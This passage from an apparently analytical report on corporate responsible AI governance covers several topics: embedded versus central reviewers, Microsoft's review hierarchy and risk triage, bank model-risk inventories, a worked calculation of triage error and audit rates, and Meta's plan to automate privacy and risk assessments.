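Advocates of embedded review argue that a reviewer who works with the engineers knows which data an assistant can read and what changed last week, which a submission form may omit. But people who know a product well may know little about its users. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were protecting, the answers were vague and inconsistent. One tester named teenagers, another named people who easily believe what they are told, and a third, an engineer at a technology company, named only customers of the company's shopping platform. Few of the testers had used research on real users to decide which harms to look for.

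Embedded reviewers can also act early. The same interviews show that testing often took place after a product was finished and just before its release, when the findings could do little to change the design. But a reviewer may attend every design meeting and still have no influence. Deng and colleagues report that responsible AI staff often have to work within timelines and budgets set by the product teams, and that managers push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. An early warning is more likely to succeed because it takes less work to act on, but a reviewer who cannot raise concerns outside the product team has little recourse if the warning fails.

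Capacity is the most practical consideration. A company that adds a product group can add reviewers along with it, whereas a central team has to argue for each new post. But many embedded reviewers may have little time for the work, and a company that counts them without reserving time for reviews will overestimate how much it can do. Three of the 17 people in Ren and colleagues' study were engineers who did red teaming on top of their main job. Deng and colleagues' review of earlier studies found that people commonly went beyond their formal roles to keep responsible AI work going, and many of the papers linked this to burnout. Earlier research summarised by Ren and colleagues found that such work often falls to volunteers, including women and members of minority groups, and rarely helps their careers.

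The two arguments are largely compatible. Reviewers most need knowledge of the product while a team is designing it, and independence when they judge the result. This is a good reason to mix the arrangements, but mixing them doesn't reduce the shortage of time and training. It also doesn't settle who prevails when the two sides disagree.

### Microsoft's arrangement, level by level

Microsoft has published an unusually detailed account of its mixed arrangement. Its responsible AI leaders report regularly to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee and ask it for guidance. The committee sees overall progress and discusses strategy and risk, but Microsoft does not describe it as reviewing individual products.

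The Responsible AI Council is below the board and meets every quarter. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, leads it with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and business functions. According to the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), each vice president is the accountable executive for their group and must ensure that it follows the company's responsible AI policies.

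Each vice president relies on a division lead, who runs the process within the division and reports on progress. Division leads work with lead champions to keep product teams informed, carry out procedures and check that teams follow the rules. Champions in the product groups help with the daily work. Microsoft started the champions programme in 2020 and added the more specialised roles as it grew. The company's description of this hierarchy does not include how many champions it has or how much of their working time they spend on the role, so outsiders cannot calculate the programme's capacity.

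The Office of Responsible AI works across these levels. It defines the roles, advises on legal requirements and runs the Sensitive Use reviews. It also decides when the company needs a new policy, then consults researchers, engineers and lawyers. A separate engineering team meanwhile builds the tools that product teams will need to comply. In 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies programme to give early guidance on capabilities that no formal policy yet covers, such as agents that operate a computer. Product groups also have some say in the rules. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the latest version of the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook.

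Testing is divided in a similar way. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing with the OECD, product teams generally do the manual red teaming for products not designated high risk, and reviewers check this work before launch. A central AI Red Team, independent of the product teams, tests the products designated high risk.

The main strength of this structure is that a named executive is accountable at each level, which makes it harder for a product group to treat safety as somebody else's job. Its main weakness is that the vice presidents accountable for their groups' compliance also run those groups, and together they make up the Council that oversees the whole programme. Scott is likewise responsible for both AI and its oversight. Smith, the board committee and the Office provide some counterweight, but how much depends on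 what happens when the Office and a vice president disagree, which an organisation chart doesn't show. Microsoft has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI concerns, so employees can raise them without going through their own managers.

### How other companies divide the work

IBM's published structure looks much like Microsoft's, with a central AI Ethics Board and "focal points" in the business units. The focal points are a product team's first contact. They handle lower-risk cases themselves and pass the harder ones to the board. This saves the board time, but it also lets the focal points decide much of what the board sees.

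Salesforce relies more on specialists to examine the riskier cases, but has the product team attest that its product meets the company's standards. Attesting makes the team answerable for the facts but no better at judging them, so the attestation's value depends on how much the specialists have checked first.

Google divides the work by layer, with separate launch reviews for models and applications. The two sets of reviewers may make different assumptions about who will handle a problem such as bad medical advice.

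All of these companies use some mixture of central teams and embedded reviewers. Their accounts describe how the process is meant to work, but not how often an embedded reviewer fails to escalate a case or how often a central team overrules a product group.

### Evidence from software security

Software security has the best figures on how many specialists and champions companies employ. In a regular study called the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), assessors interview companies, record which security activities they carry out, and score each company by the number of activities. Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) covers 130 firms that together have about 3,600 central security staff, 7,500 champions, 270,000 developers and 97,000 applications.

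These totals work out at one central specialist for every 75 developers and every 27 applications. There were roughly two champions for each specialist, but 50 firms had no champions. The other 80 had an average of 93 and a median of 40, so a few large programmes pull up the average. Security Boulevard's *BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019) gives a similar ratio of one specialist for every 73 developers. The two ratios may not be comparable, because the 2019 figure is an average across firms, in which a small firm may count as much as a large one. The average central group grew from 13.1 people in the 2019 report to about 28 by 2023.

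More recent editions give less detail on the numbers of central staff and champions. Black Duck's summary of BSIMM15 lists 121 firms with 11,100 "security professionals" and 270,000 developers. Both totals may have been carried over from BSIMM14, which gave the same figures for 130 firms and counted central staff and champions together in the 11,100. Black Duck's (2026) announcement of BSIMM16 covers 111 firms and 223,700 developers but gives no number for either group. It does report a 29 per cent increase in organisations that share security expertise through open collaboration channels, where a developer can ask a specialist a question without waiting for a course.

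Firms with champions score higher. One comparison in Black Duck's 2023 report shows that 88 per cent of the highest-scoring firms had a champions programme, against 38 per cent of the lowest-scoring. Another part of the report gives more than 80 per cent and 20 per cent. In BSIMM15, according to Information Security Buzz, the figures were 90 per cent and 32 per cent. These gaps are large, but they do not show that champions improve security. Older programmes tend both to score higher and to have champions, and Black Duck says it lacks the data to tell cause from effect. The score also measures security activity, and a firm can do a lot of it and still ship a product with a serious flaw.

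The survey is therefore good evidence that champions are a common way to extend a small central team, but weaker evidence that they would work as well for AI, where a failure depends more on who is using the product.

### What practitioners report

Interview studies show how people experience this work. In 2021, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners. Deng and colleagues count their study among the early papers that found that fast-moving, profit-driven companies gave responsible AI work too few resources. In 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers who were trying to bring ethics into product development. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, these workers struggled to prioritise ethics under launch pressure and to express it in the numbers their companies valued, and reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. They also took a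 personal risk when they raised concerns, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

Among the studies covered by Deng and colleagues' 2026 review, those published before about 2022 mostly describe individual advocates who improvised, some of whom found bias by accident. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe dedicated jobs and routine procedures. At some companies, managers now consider good documentation when they judge staff performance, which gives people a career reason to do it. The 26 practitioners whom one researcher interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

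More than 120 of the 161 papers say that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and the complaint appears in papers from the earliest to the most recent. Teams are often severely understaffed, particularly in design, policy and work with users, which are the skills needed for the calf-pain problem. The people in those roles also have little job security. Start-ups struggle more than large companies, some of which have dedicated teams.

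The review also finds that communication is a particular problem for mixed arrangements, because engineers and non-engineers must explain their work to each other every time a case moves between the product group and the centre. Engineers often cannot explain test results to managers and compliance staff, while people trained in law, ethics or design struggle to turn a policy into instructions that engineers can follow. Companies can reduce the difficulty with shared templates or staff who translate between the groups, but these also take time.

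Deng and colleagues' evidence is broad but has clear limits. Most of the studies rely on interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only two ran controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. People who agree to discuss their frustrations may be more frustrated than their colleagues. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the subject closely but also have a stake in it, although their conclusions are unflattering to industry. The review does not compare the failure rates of central and embedded teams.

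*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is a smaller study of one company. In 2023, the researchers observed three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. They also interviewed two governance champions and three data scientists. They had expected to refine the company's responsible AI tools but concluded that getting people to engage with the tools was the more pressing problem. A champion can do little for a colleague who believes the process doesn't apply to their model. The researchers warn against generalising from a single company, but observing people at work gave them evidence that interviews alone would miss.

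Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China. More than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, and five were university researchers, so the study is better evidence about new testers than about established central teams. It found that companies often combined the jobs of attacking a system and defending it. A tester who also recommends repairs can make sure they are carried out, but someone who designed a safeguard may be reluctant to prove that it does not work.

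### When companies close or move their safety teams

A reorganisation tests a team's independence because it shows who can close or move the team and on what grounds. In March 2023 Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that Microsoft had laid off its whole Ethics and Society team during wider job cuts. The team had helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to products, and had shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Critics said its loss left a gap between the principles and the design of products. Microsoft responded that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI.

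Both accounts can be true. The company kept the office that wrote the rules and may well have employed more reviewers overall, but it lost an experienced group that turned general rules into specific designs. Practitioners say this skill is in short supply.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, The Information reported, moving most members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Earlier that year, Business Insider had reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length to get anything adopted. If so, the team may have lost less independence than the headlines suggested, and its members may have gained influence over design. But most of them now worked for the group whose products most needed sceptical review.

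Google's Responsible Innovation team, which had reviewed projects against the company's AI principles, lost its leader in early 2024. Wired reported that most of the remaining staff moved to the trust and safety organisation. Google said the change would strengthen the work and extend it across the company. Because the staff moved from one central team to another, the change weakens the argument about independence less than Meta's did. The danger was that a large department dealing with daily abuse would have less time for the slower question of whether a product should exist.

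In October 2025 Meta also cut jobs in its risk review organisation. It told staff that more consistent, automated processes had reduced the need for manual work. This differs from moving reviewers closer to engineers, because Meta expected to need fewer reviewers.

Companies usually argue that safety staff achieve more when they work near the product, and the evidence on early influence supports this. Critics reply that a reviewer who works for the product group cannot easily oppose it, a concern supported by the interviews. Which argument is stronger in a given case depends on what oversight remains outside the product group. Microsoft kept a central office that could still set rules and review sensitive cases, so its closure of a separate team was less serious for independence than it first appears. However, the news reports cover only staff and reporting lines, not how many launches each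 team had changed or delayed before it was closed or moved, or whether anyone did so afterwards.

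## Listing the products and sorting them by risk

Reviewers can examine only the products they know about, so the work starts with an inventory. If a product is missing from the inventory, nobody sends its team a questionnaire or assigns it a risk level. The inventory also has to show what each product is built from. When Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, it opens companion cases for other services that use similar models, so it needs to know which services those are.

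### What counts as one item

An entry in the inventory could stand for a model, a product, a feature, a release or a use. A list of models would show that a company has an image generator but not that a children's learning app relies on it. A list of products would include the app but might not show that its team changed the model last week.

Microsoft first sorts AI by its own role, as developer or deployer. The Developer Chapter of its 2026 Responsible AI Standard covers AI that the company builds, divided into models, platform services and applications. Each team must first "know" its technology, which means finding out whether any capability or use calls for extra assessment. The new Deployer Chapter covers applications that other companies build and Microsoft offers to its employees or to the public through its own websites and products.

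Microsoft (2022), in a guide for teams assessing the impact of their systems, decides whether a new feature needs its own assessment by looking at the system's uses. An intended use is defined by who will use the system, what for, and where. Similar people doing similar tasks in similar places count as one use, while different tasks or goals count separately because they are likely to cause different harms. With face recognition, for example, letting staff into an office is one use and giving visitors to a hotel lobby a personalised experience is another. A feature that only opened the office door faster would not add a use. The team has to answer the same set of questions for each use.

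Replacing the model inside a product leaves its uses unchanged but may change every answer it gives. Under the previous version of its Standard, first published in 2022, Microsoft (2024) required teams to update their impact assessment at least once a year, when they added an intended use, and before each new release stage. A new model did not require an update, so by that rule alone a team could change models and go months without revising its assessment. In 2024, Microsoft saw more teams submit cases to a separate review of generative AI after upgrading the underlying model, adding languages, or adding images and sound, so that review caught at least some model changes. The 2026 inventory is also meant to support component reviews, in which reviewers look at the parts that make up a product. Microsoft does not say in its description whether a change to one part reopens the review of every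 application that uses it.

For a bought-in application, the team checks whether the planned use is sensitive or restricted (two classes explained below). It also reads the developer's documentation on what the application can do, where it fails and how people might misuse it. Once the team has a plan, it records the intended uses, the operating context and the known limitations in an internal asset registry. If risks remain, it writes them down and explains why it is going ahead. Because an entry describes a deployment more than a piece of software, the same transcription program could need one entry for office meetings and another for medical appointments.

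Even a system that Microsoft builds for a single customer falls under the developer rules. The customer's data and setting may be the only new things about such a system, but they can make it risky.

Agents that employees build for themselves are the hardest to count. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of agents operate inside Microsoft. Even 200,000 would take about 80 years to review at the company's present rate of nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews a year. Agent 365, Microsoft's software for managing agents, therefore compiles much of the list automatically. It records each agent's owner, the platform it was built on, where it appears to users, its lifecycle stage and its intended users. Microsoft tells customers that the registry also covers agents they register themselves and "shadow agents", which people run without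 the IT department's approval. The registry can list only the shadow agents it detects.

These fields identify an agent and the person responsible for it. They don't show whether it ranks job applicants or books meeting rooms, although Agent 365 also gathers signals about usage and risk that may indicate this. Some internal agents become almost like products. Microsoft's Licensing Navigator, which comes under the Developer Chapter, answers more than 1,000 questions a week about the company's licensing terms for hundreds of employees. In its account of the two chapters, Microsoft doesn't say how many users an employee's private agent must have, or what kind of task it must do, before it needs its own review.

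### How banks list their models

Banks have more experience with such lists. They use statistical models to set prices, estimate losses and decide who gets a loan. US regulators have had guidance on the risks of these models since 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance calls it common practice for a bank to keep comprehensive information on every model in use or under development. An effective inventory has enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together.

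The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The definition keeps the list short, but it also leaves out spreadsheets in which a single wrong cell could be costly.

Banks then sort the listed models by materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, measured for example by the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that helps meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks as riskier. Models that the bank considers immaterial stay on the list, and the bank monitors how well they perform and which conditions could make them material later. An AI company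 could similarly note, beside each low-risk product, the change that would make it high-risk, such as a connection to users' email.

The Federal Reserve also expects banks to assess the combined risk of their models, because models that share data, assumptions or methods can go wrong at the same time. This matters even more to a company that runs hundreds of products on a few models. If reviewers score each product separately, they may give every product a low risk score and still miss a single fault that could affect them all. The Federal Reserve also expects banks to do further analysis when they use a model beyond its original purpose, and to validate models from outside suppliers, even though the supplier may withhold the code and data. Both expectations carry over easily to AI products.

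*Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the other two regulators, says the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank could therefore follow the guidance in full and leave its chatbots off the model inventory, though regulators still expect it to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. In April the agencies were planning to ask banks for information about their use of AI. The guidance is therefore good evidence of what regulators consider sound practice for older kinds of model, but it does not show how complete banks' lists are.

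### From questionnaire to specialist review

Once a product is on the list at Microsoft, its team answers factual triage questions. The company's report does not reproduce them, but an example might be whether the product remembers earlier conversations. The routing software applies rules to the answers and assigns a risk level, which determines the requirements the team must meet. Microsoft recently updated these rules, partly to help non-specialist employees understand the initial risks of what they are building.

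Microsoft explains that core requirements always apply, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as the most capable models, agents or "sensitive interactions". Sensitive interactions are open-ended conversations in which a product remembers its users and adapts to them, so some people may become emotionally attached to it. Teams must use techniques that stop such a product from acting like a person, and must give young users stronger protection. A homework helper that remembered its pupils would probably have to meet these rules as well as the core requirements for applications, while a tool that sorted invoices would probably have to meet only the core ones.

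Specialists then examine the cases the rules flag. Microsoft has also added quality control to check that each assessment suits the product.

The design lets the company add a question, a routing rule and a set of requirements for a new kind of product without rewriting the rest of the system. But teams whose products went through triage earlier won't have answered the new question. To address this, the previous Standard required teams to compare their systems with the current definitions of sensitive and restricted uses at least once a year.

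### Sensitive and restricted uses

A product needs a Sensitive Use review at Microsoft if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any one of three criteria:

- It could have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to health care could.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. Microsoft's example is a safety alert system in an industrial workplace.
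- It could restrict or undermine people's human rights, as in the earlier example of cameras in public spaces.

The words "or misuse" widen the criteria considerably. Microsoft's 2022 guide gives the example of an imaginary hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay, so that staff can allocate beds. The guide tells teams to list every possible use, however outlandish. The imaginary team realises that insurers could use the predictions to refuse payment for longer stays and that staff could use them to turn patients away. The guide calls these "unsupported uses" because the team has not designed or tested the system for them. They still count for triage, and the team concludes that every use on its list is sensitive.

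Small differences in wording can change how a product is sorted. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page, covers AI that might "directly result in the denial of consequential services" such as housing, insurance or health care. An assistant that summarises loan applications for a bank officer doesn't directly deny anyone a loan, so a team reading the page might conclude that this category doesn't apply. But a misleading summary could easily affect a person's chances, so the assistant would probably meet the broader criterion in the 2026 report.

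Reviewers often add requirements that go beyond the baseline. For example, Microsoft describes a review of Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary section of radiology reports. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team kept the feature off by default and prevented drafts from entering a patient's record until a radiologist had reviewed and signed them.

The Office of Responsible AI keeps a separate list of restricted uses, which it updates periodically. Microsoft says these uses are subject to specific restrictions, typically on development or deployment, which need not mean a ban. The Deployer Chapter is stricter and says that bought-in applications in restricted categories "cannot proceed". When the European Union's AI Act prohibited some practices, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or characteristics), Microsoft created new restricted uses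 to match. It matters a great deal whether a use is listed as sensitive or restricted, because reviewers of a Sensitive Use work out how to make the product acceptable, which is not possible if the use is banned.

Over 30 per cent of the 450 or more Sensitive Use cases in the year to June 2026 involved agents, including agents that operate a computer, or autonomy in office software. Nearly 30 per cent were custom solutions, and the two groups may overlap. Among the custom cases, nearly 21 per cent (about 28 cases) concerned health care and life sciences, and 10 per cent (about 13) concerned financial services. These figures cover only the cases that teams submitted, so the high share of agents may mean that agents are often risky, that Microsoft is building many of them, or that teams have learned to report them.

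### Sorting by use, capability, reach or novelty

Microsoft's three criteria are about how a product is used, but it has also reviewed products for other reasons. Copilot Cowork qualified for a Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities. Copilot Voice, which let people talk to Microsoft's assistant, went through one in 2024, and Microsoft explained that voice and audio brought novel risks. Companies could also sort products by number of users. Each method works well for some products but puts others at the wrong level of risk.

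Sorting by use is the most direct method when a product has a clear purpose. It works less well for general assistants, whose stated purpose is to help with anything. People ask Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing and the ordinary Copilot, more than 50 million health questions a day. Triage based only on stated purpose would flag Copilot Health but could pass the ordinary Copilot, which was already answering many of the same questions.

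Sorting by model capability can identify dangers before anyone has chosen a use. In its 2025 filing, Microsoft listed three capabilities that it tracks in advanced models: giving significant help to someone developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, giving significant help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and completing expert-level tasks autonomously. Teams may deploy a model with low or medium risk in these areas if they add appropriate safeguards. A high or critical rating leads to further review, and the company says it will pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough. The imaginary hospital system would pass this test easily because it can't write malware or design a weapon, but a wrong prediction could still leave a sick patient without a bed.

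The number of users is easy to measure, and it matters because a rare failure will happen more often in a popular product. But it can understate a product's effects. In an early trial of Smart Impression, just over 100 radiologists produced 40,000 reports, or hundreds of patient reports per user. Sorting by user count would have classed it as a tiny product. The banks' idea of exposure works better here because it measures what the output affects.

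Novelty is a reasonable warning sign because people have little experience of how a new technology fails, but familiar products can also do serious harm. The OCC issued guidance on credit scoring in 1997, and a score can still help decide whether a family gets a mortgage. A company that reserved its specialists for new technology would have them review a new photo effect, while a credit scoring system would go through without specialist review.

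Because the four methods fail on different products, a company can combine them and send a product to specialists if any one method flags it. This rule would catch all four examples above, but specialists would also have to review many more harmless products.

### A worked example

Suppose teams submit 2,500 products, which is close to Microsoft's annual total, and 100 of them are high-risk. Suppose also that triage catches 90 per cent of the high-risk products and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 2,400. All of these figures except the number of submissions are invented.

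Cases for specialists = (0.90 × 100) + (0.10 × 2,400) = 90 + 240 = 330

High-risk products missed = (1 − 0.90) × 100 = 10

Only 90 of the 330 flagged cases, or 27 per cent, are high-risk. The system classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly, but there are 24 low-risk products for every high-risk one, so even a small error rate among the low-risk products produces many false alarms. Specialists who keep opening low-risk cases may start to expect them and read less carefully.

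The ten missed products are somewhere among the 2,170 that triage did not flag. To look for them, the company audits 200 of these at random. The chance that the audit finds none of the ten is

C(2,160, 200) ÷ C(2,170, 200) ≈ (1 − 200/2,170)¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each missed product has about a 91 per cent chance of escaping the audit, and the chance that all ten escape is about 38 per cent.

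A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that triage works. If triage had missed 30 products instead of ten, an audit of this size would still find none of them about one time in 20. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten, the company would need to audit about 560 cases, more than the 330 its specialists already have.

The company can also move the threshold at which triage flags a product. The table shows invented results for a stricter and a looser threshold, calculated with the same formulas.

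| Threshold for flagging | High-risk products caught | Other products wrongly flagged | Cases for specialists | High-risk products missed | Chance that an audit of 200 finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 5% | 200 | 20 | 16% |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 330 | 10 | 38% |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 575 | 5 | 58% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 130 cases and catches ten more high-risk products, or 13 extra reviews for each. Moving to the low threshold adds another 245 cases and catches only five more, or 49 extra reviews for each. Those reviews may still be worthwhile if a missed product could kill someone. But if the company hires no more specialists, the average time for each case falls by about 43 per cent, and the specialists may overlook problems in products that were correctly flagged in triage.

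An audit finds more missed products if the company knows which cases are most likely to contain them. Suppose that eight of the ten missed products are among 400 cases that fell just below the threshold. If the company draws its 200 audits from that group, the chance of missing all eight is below 1 per cent. But the company would learn nothing about the other 1,770 unflagged cases, so a careful company would also draw some audits from all the unflagged cases.

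The calculation also treats the ten errors as separate, when several may have the same cause. If five teams misread the same question, finding one of their errors lets the company recheck every team that gave the same answer. But the calculation also assumes that an auditor who checks a high-risk product will recognise it as high-risk. An auditor who reads only the team's original answers will probably repeat the team's mistake.

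### When teams describe their own products

The 90 per cent in the example requires the team to describe its product accurately and the rules to flag the product from that description. If 95 per cent of the teams with high-risk products describe them accurately, and the rules flag 95 per cent of those, triage catches about 90 per cent. If only 80 per cent describe them accurately, the same rules catch 76 per cent, and the company misses 24 high-risk products instead of ten. Even perfect rules would then catch only 80 per cent, assuming that every misdescribed product passes as low-risk.

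Teams have an incentive to make their products sound low-risk. A Sensitive Use review takes time and often ends in extra requirements, which immediately affect a team close to its launch date. The harm from a missed risk comes later, if at all, and mostly falls on other people. This incentive can distort a team's answers even when nobody lies. For example, a team can write that its intended users are adults while expecting teenagers to try the product.

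A penalty for false answers, like the one in the Security Development Lifecycle, works when someone can check the answers. That is one advantage of Microsoft's factual questions. It is much harder to punish a team for being too optimistic about how people will use its product.

Teams may make more errors through ignorance than through dishonesty, since studies of practitioners report a lack of training. Factual questions reduce the need for training, but they don't help when the team doesn't know the facts. For example, the developers of a general assistant can truthfully answer that they have not designed a health product.

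Platforms are hard to sort by risk because customers decide what the technology is for. The 2022 Microsoft guide tells a team whose platform could serve many settings to "list one or a few examples" of its use. Such examples are a sensible way to start a discussion about possible harms, but a poor basis for triage because the team chooses them. The developers of a speech recognition service could list captions for lectures, leave out police interviews and still follow the instructions.

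One way companies can check the answers is to have experts read them. When Microsoft prepared for the EU's bans, it wrote questions to reveal whether a system might involve a prohibited practice and sent them to its engineering teams, including those with systems already on the market. Experts reviewed the replies and contacted teams whose answers were unclear. This kind of review should catch vague or contradictory answers, but it may miss wrong answers that are clear and confident. Answers also go out of date. Customers who want restricted services such as face recognition may have to confirm later that their information is still accurate, and a company could ask its own teams to do the same.

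Another check is to collect facts without asking anyone. Agent 365 does this for an agent's owner and platform, and in 2025 Microsoft was connecting its review software to its model training systems so that the software could record training details automatically. Automatic collection keeps teams from forgetting or distorting facts, but it works mainly for technical facts, because system logs don't record why a team built a product or who will be harmed if it fails.

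In a more demanding check, a reviewer would independently answer the same questions for a random sample of products, using the design documents and a working copy. Comparing the two sets of answers would show which questions teams get wrong and how many products end up at the wrong risk level. Careless mistakes should make products look riskier about as often as they make them look safer, so if nearly all the mistakes made products look safer, the likely causes would be incentives or a shared blind spot.

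There is little published evidence on how reliable these questionnaires are. Microsoft says its new quality control strengthens confidence in the assessments, but its description of the process doesn't include the share of answers that reviewers corrected or the share of products they moved to a higher risk level.

The nearest figures to an error rate for internal questionnaires come from the issues that people report to Microsoft's security response centre. In 2025 more than 600 of these became full AI safety or security cases. The company classified 28 per cent of cases as "not a vulnerability" and another 7.4 per cent as "not a safety harm", so people can evidently read the same published definitions and disagree with Microsoft about what they cover. But outside researchers may hope for a reward or public credit, which gives them reason to report too much, while a product team facing a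 deadline has reason to report too little. The error rate for internal questionnaires could therefore be higher or lower, and the errors would probably tend towards under-reporting.

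## Letting AI do part of the review

Microsoft and Salesforce use software to sort product teams' questionnaires. Meta planned to go further, according to internal documents from 2025, with a system that gives most teams an immediate decision on their product. This would include privacy reviews that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires of Meta. Meta and its critics disagree about how much judgement this leaves to a machine, partly because "automation" can mean at least four different things.

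### Four kinds of automation

The table applies each kind to the assistant that remembers users' symptoms between conversations.

| Kind | What the software does | Typical error | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing a form | Sends the team's answers to privacy reviewers | Leaves out the clinicians | The manager of the review process |
| Applying fixed rules | Finds that the feature stores health data and requires a way to delete it | Ignores the danger of a shared family account, because nobody wrote a rule about one | The experts who wrote the rules, or the team if its answers were wrong |
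| Suggesting risks | An AI model reads the design and drafts a list of risks for a reviewer | Omits a serious risk or adds an imaginary one | The reviewer who accepts the list |
| Deciding | An AI model approves the feature or sets conditions, with no reviewer | Misses a serious risk, and nobody notices before launch | The executive who authorised the system |

Fixed rules give the same answer to the same facts, so an expert can trace a bad decision to one rule and correct it. Until the rule is corrected, the mistake affects every product it covers. Rules can also fail in the code that applies them. In April 2018, Facebook (now Meta) introduced a limit that should have cut off an outside app's access to a person's data if the person hadn't used the app for 90 days. According to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, the code didn't block access through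 the accounts of the person's friends. Some apps kept receiving non-public information, and an engineer didn't notice the gap until June 2020.

An AI model can flag risks that no written rule covers. But its assessment of a feature may change when a team describes the same feature in different words, and correcting the model is harder than rewriting a rule.

Whether a model suggests or decides depends on what people do with its output. If a reviewer has one minute to approve each draft, the model is in practice deciding. The reviewer still signs the approval, but much of the responsibility belongs to the manager who set that workload.

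### Privacy review under the FTC's orders

The FTC has overseen Meta's handling of personal information since an agreement in 2012. In 2019 the US government filed a new complaint accusing Facebook of, among other things, misrepresenting how it would use phone numbers people had provided for a security feature, according to the FTC. The company settled for $5 billion, and a federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

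The order that followed expanded Meta's duties. According to the FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause*, Meta must conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and must document its decisions about reducing the risks. Having to review every change helps explain why Meta wanted to automate. Meta's *Privacy progress update*, an undated page, gives an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices reviewed each month, or about 21,600 a year. Most companies can exempt small changes from review, but Meta has much less freedom to exempt them from privacy review.

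The order covers less than Meta's own review programme. It protects information about people, and "integrity" in the order means protecting that information from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification. At Meta, an "integrity" review covers issues such as violent content and the spread of falsehoods. A chatbot could therefore pass the privacy review the order requires and still give dangerous medical advice.

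An independent assessor must examine the privacy programme every two years after an initial assessment. The consulting firm Protiviti completed the initial assessment in June 2021, covering the six months to April. The legal news service MLex obtained the opening pages of the 230-page report. According to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, Protiviti found "meaningful progress" and called the programme "logical and appropriately comprehensive", but it also found gaps and weaknesses and concluded that "substantial additional work is required".

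The FTC was harsher, and in May 2023 it accused Meta of failing to establish an effective privacy programme. It wrote that the deficiencies presented "substantial risks to the public". WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) notes that heavy redactions hide what the assessor had found. The agency wanted Meta to stop releasing new or modified products until an independent assessor was satisfied with the programme, according to Fortune's *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations* (2023). Meta (2024) replied that it had addressed all the 2021 findings and that the assessor had affirmed the programme's design in a 2023 report.

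Both sides relied on the same assessor, and outsiders can't check either claim without the missing pages. But the gaps Protiviti found in 2021 arose when people still did almost all of the reviewing, so an automated system has to be compared with a human process that had known weaknesses.

### What the internal documents described

On 31 May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR published *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report on internal Meta documents. It said the company would soon automate up to 90 per cent of all its risk assessments. Until then, human assessors had to approve an update before it could reach users.

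Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision", which Allyn and Bond describe as AI-driven. The decision lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met them. People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks and those for which a team wants more feedback. Manual review is no longer the default, however, and the product team decides whether to request it.

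The documents also showed that Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and integrity. For users in the European Union, decisions and oversight would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. The Information had reported in February that privacy teams might lose the power to delay launches, according to EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*.

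Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He thought Meta could usefully automate some of the work, but that reviews would get worse if it automated too much. An anonymous former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and therefore more harm.

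### Meta's reply

Meta told NPR that the changes would streamline decisions, that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", and that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it was auditing the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. The company told Fortune that technology added "consistency and predictability" to low-risk decisions (Burleigh, 2025, *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI to review privacy*). It neither confirmed nor denied the details NPR had reported. Meta's deputy privacy chief said that AI does not make risk decisions at the company.

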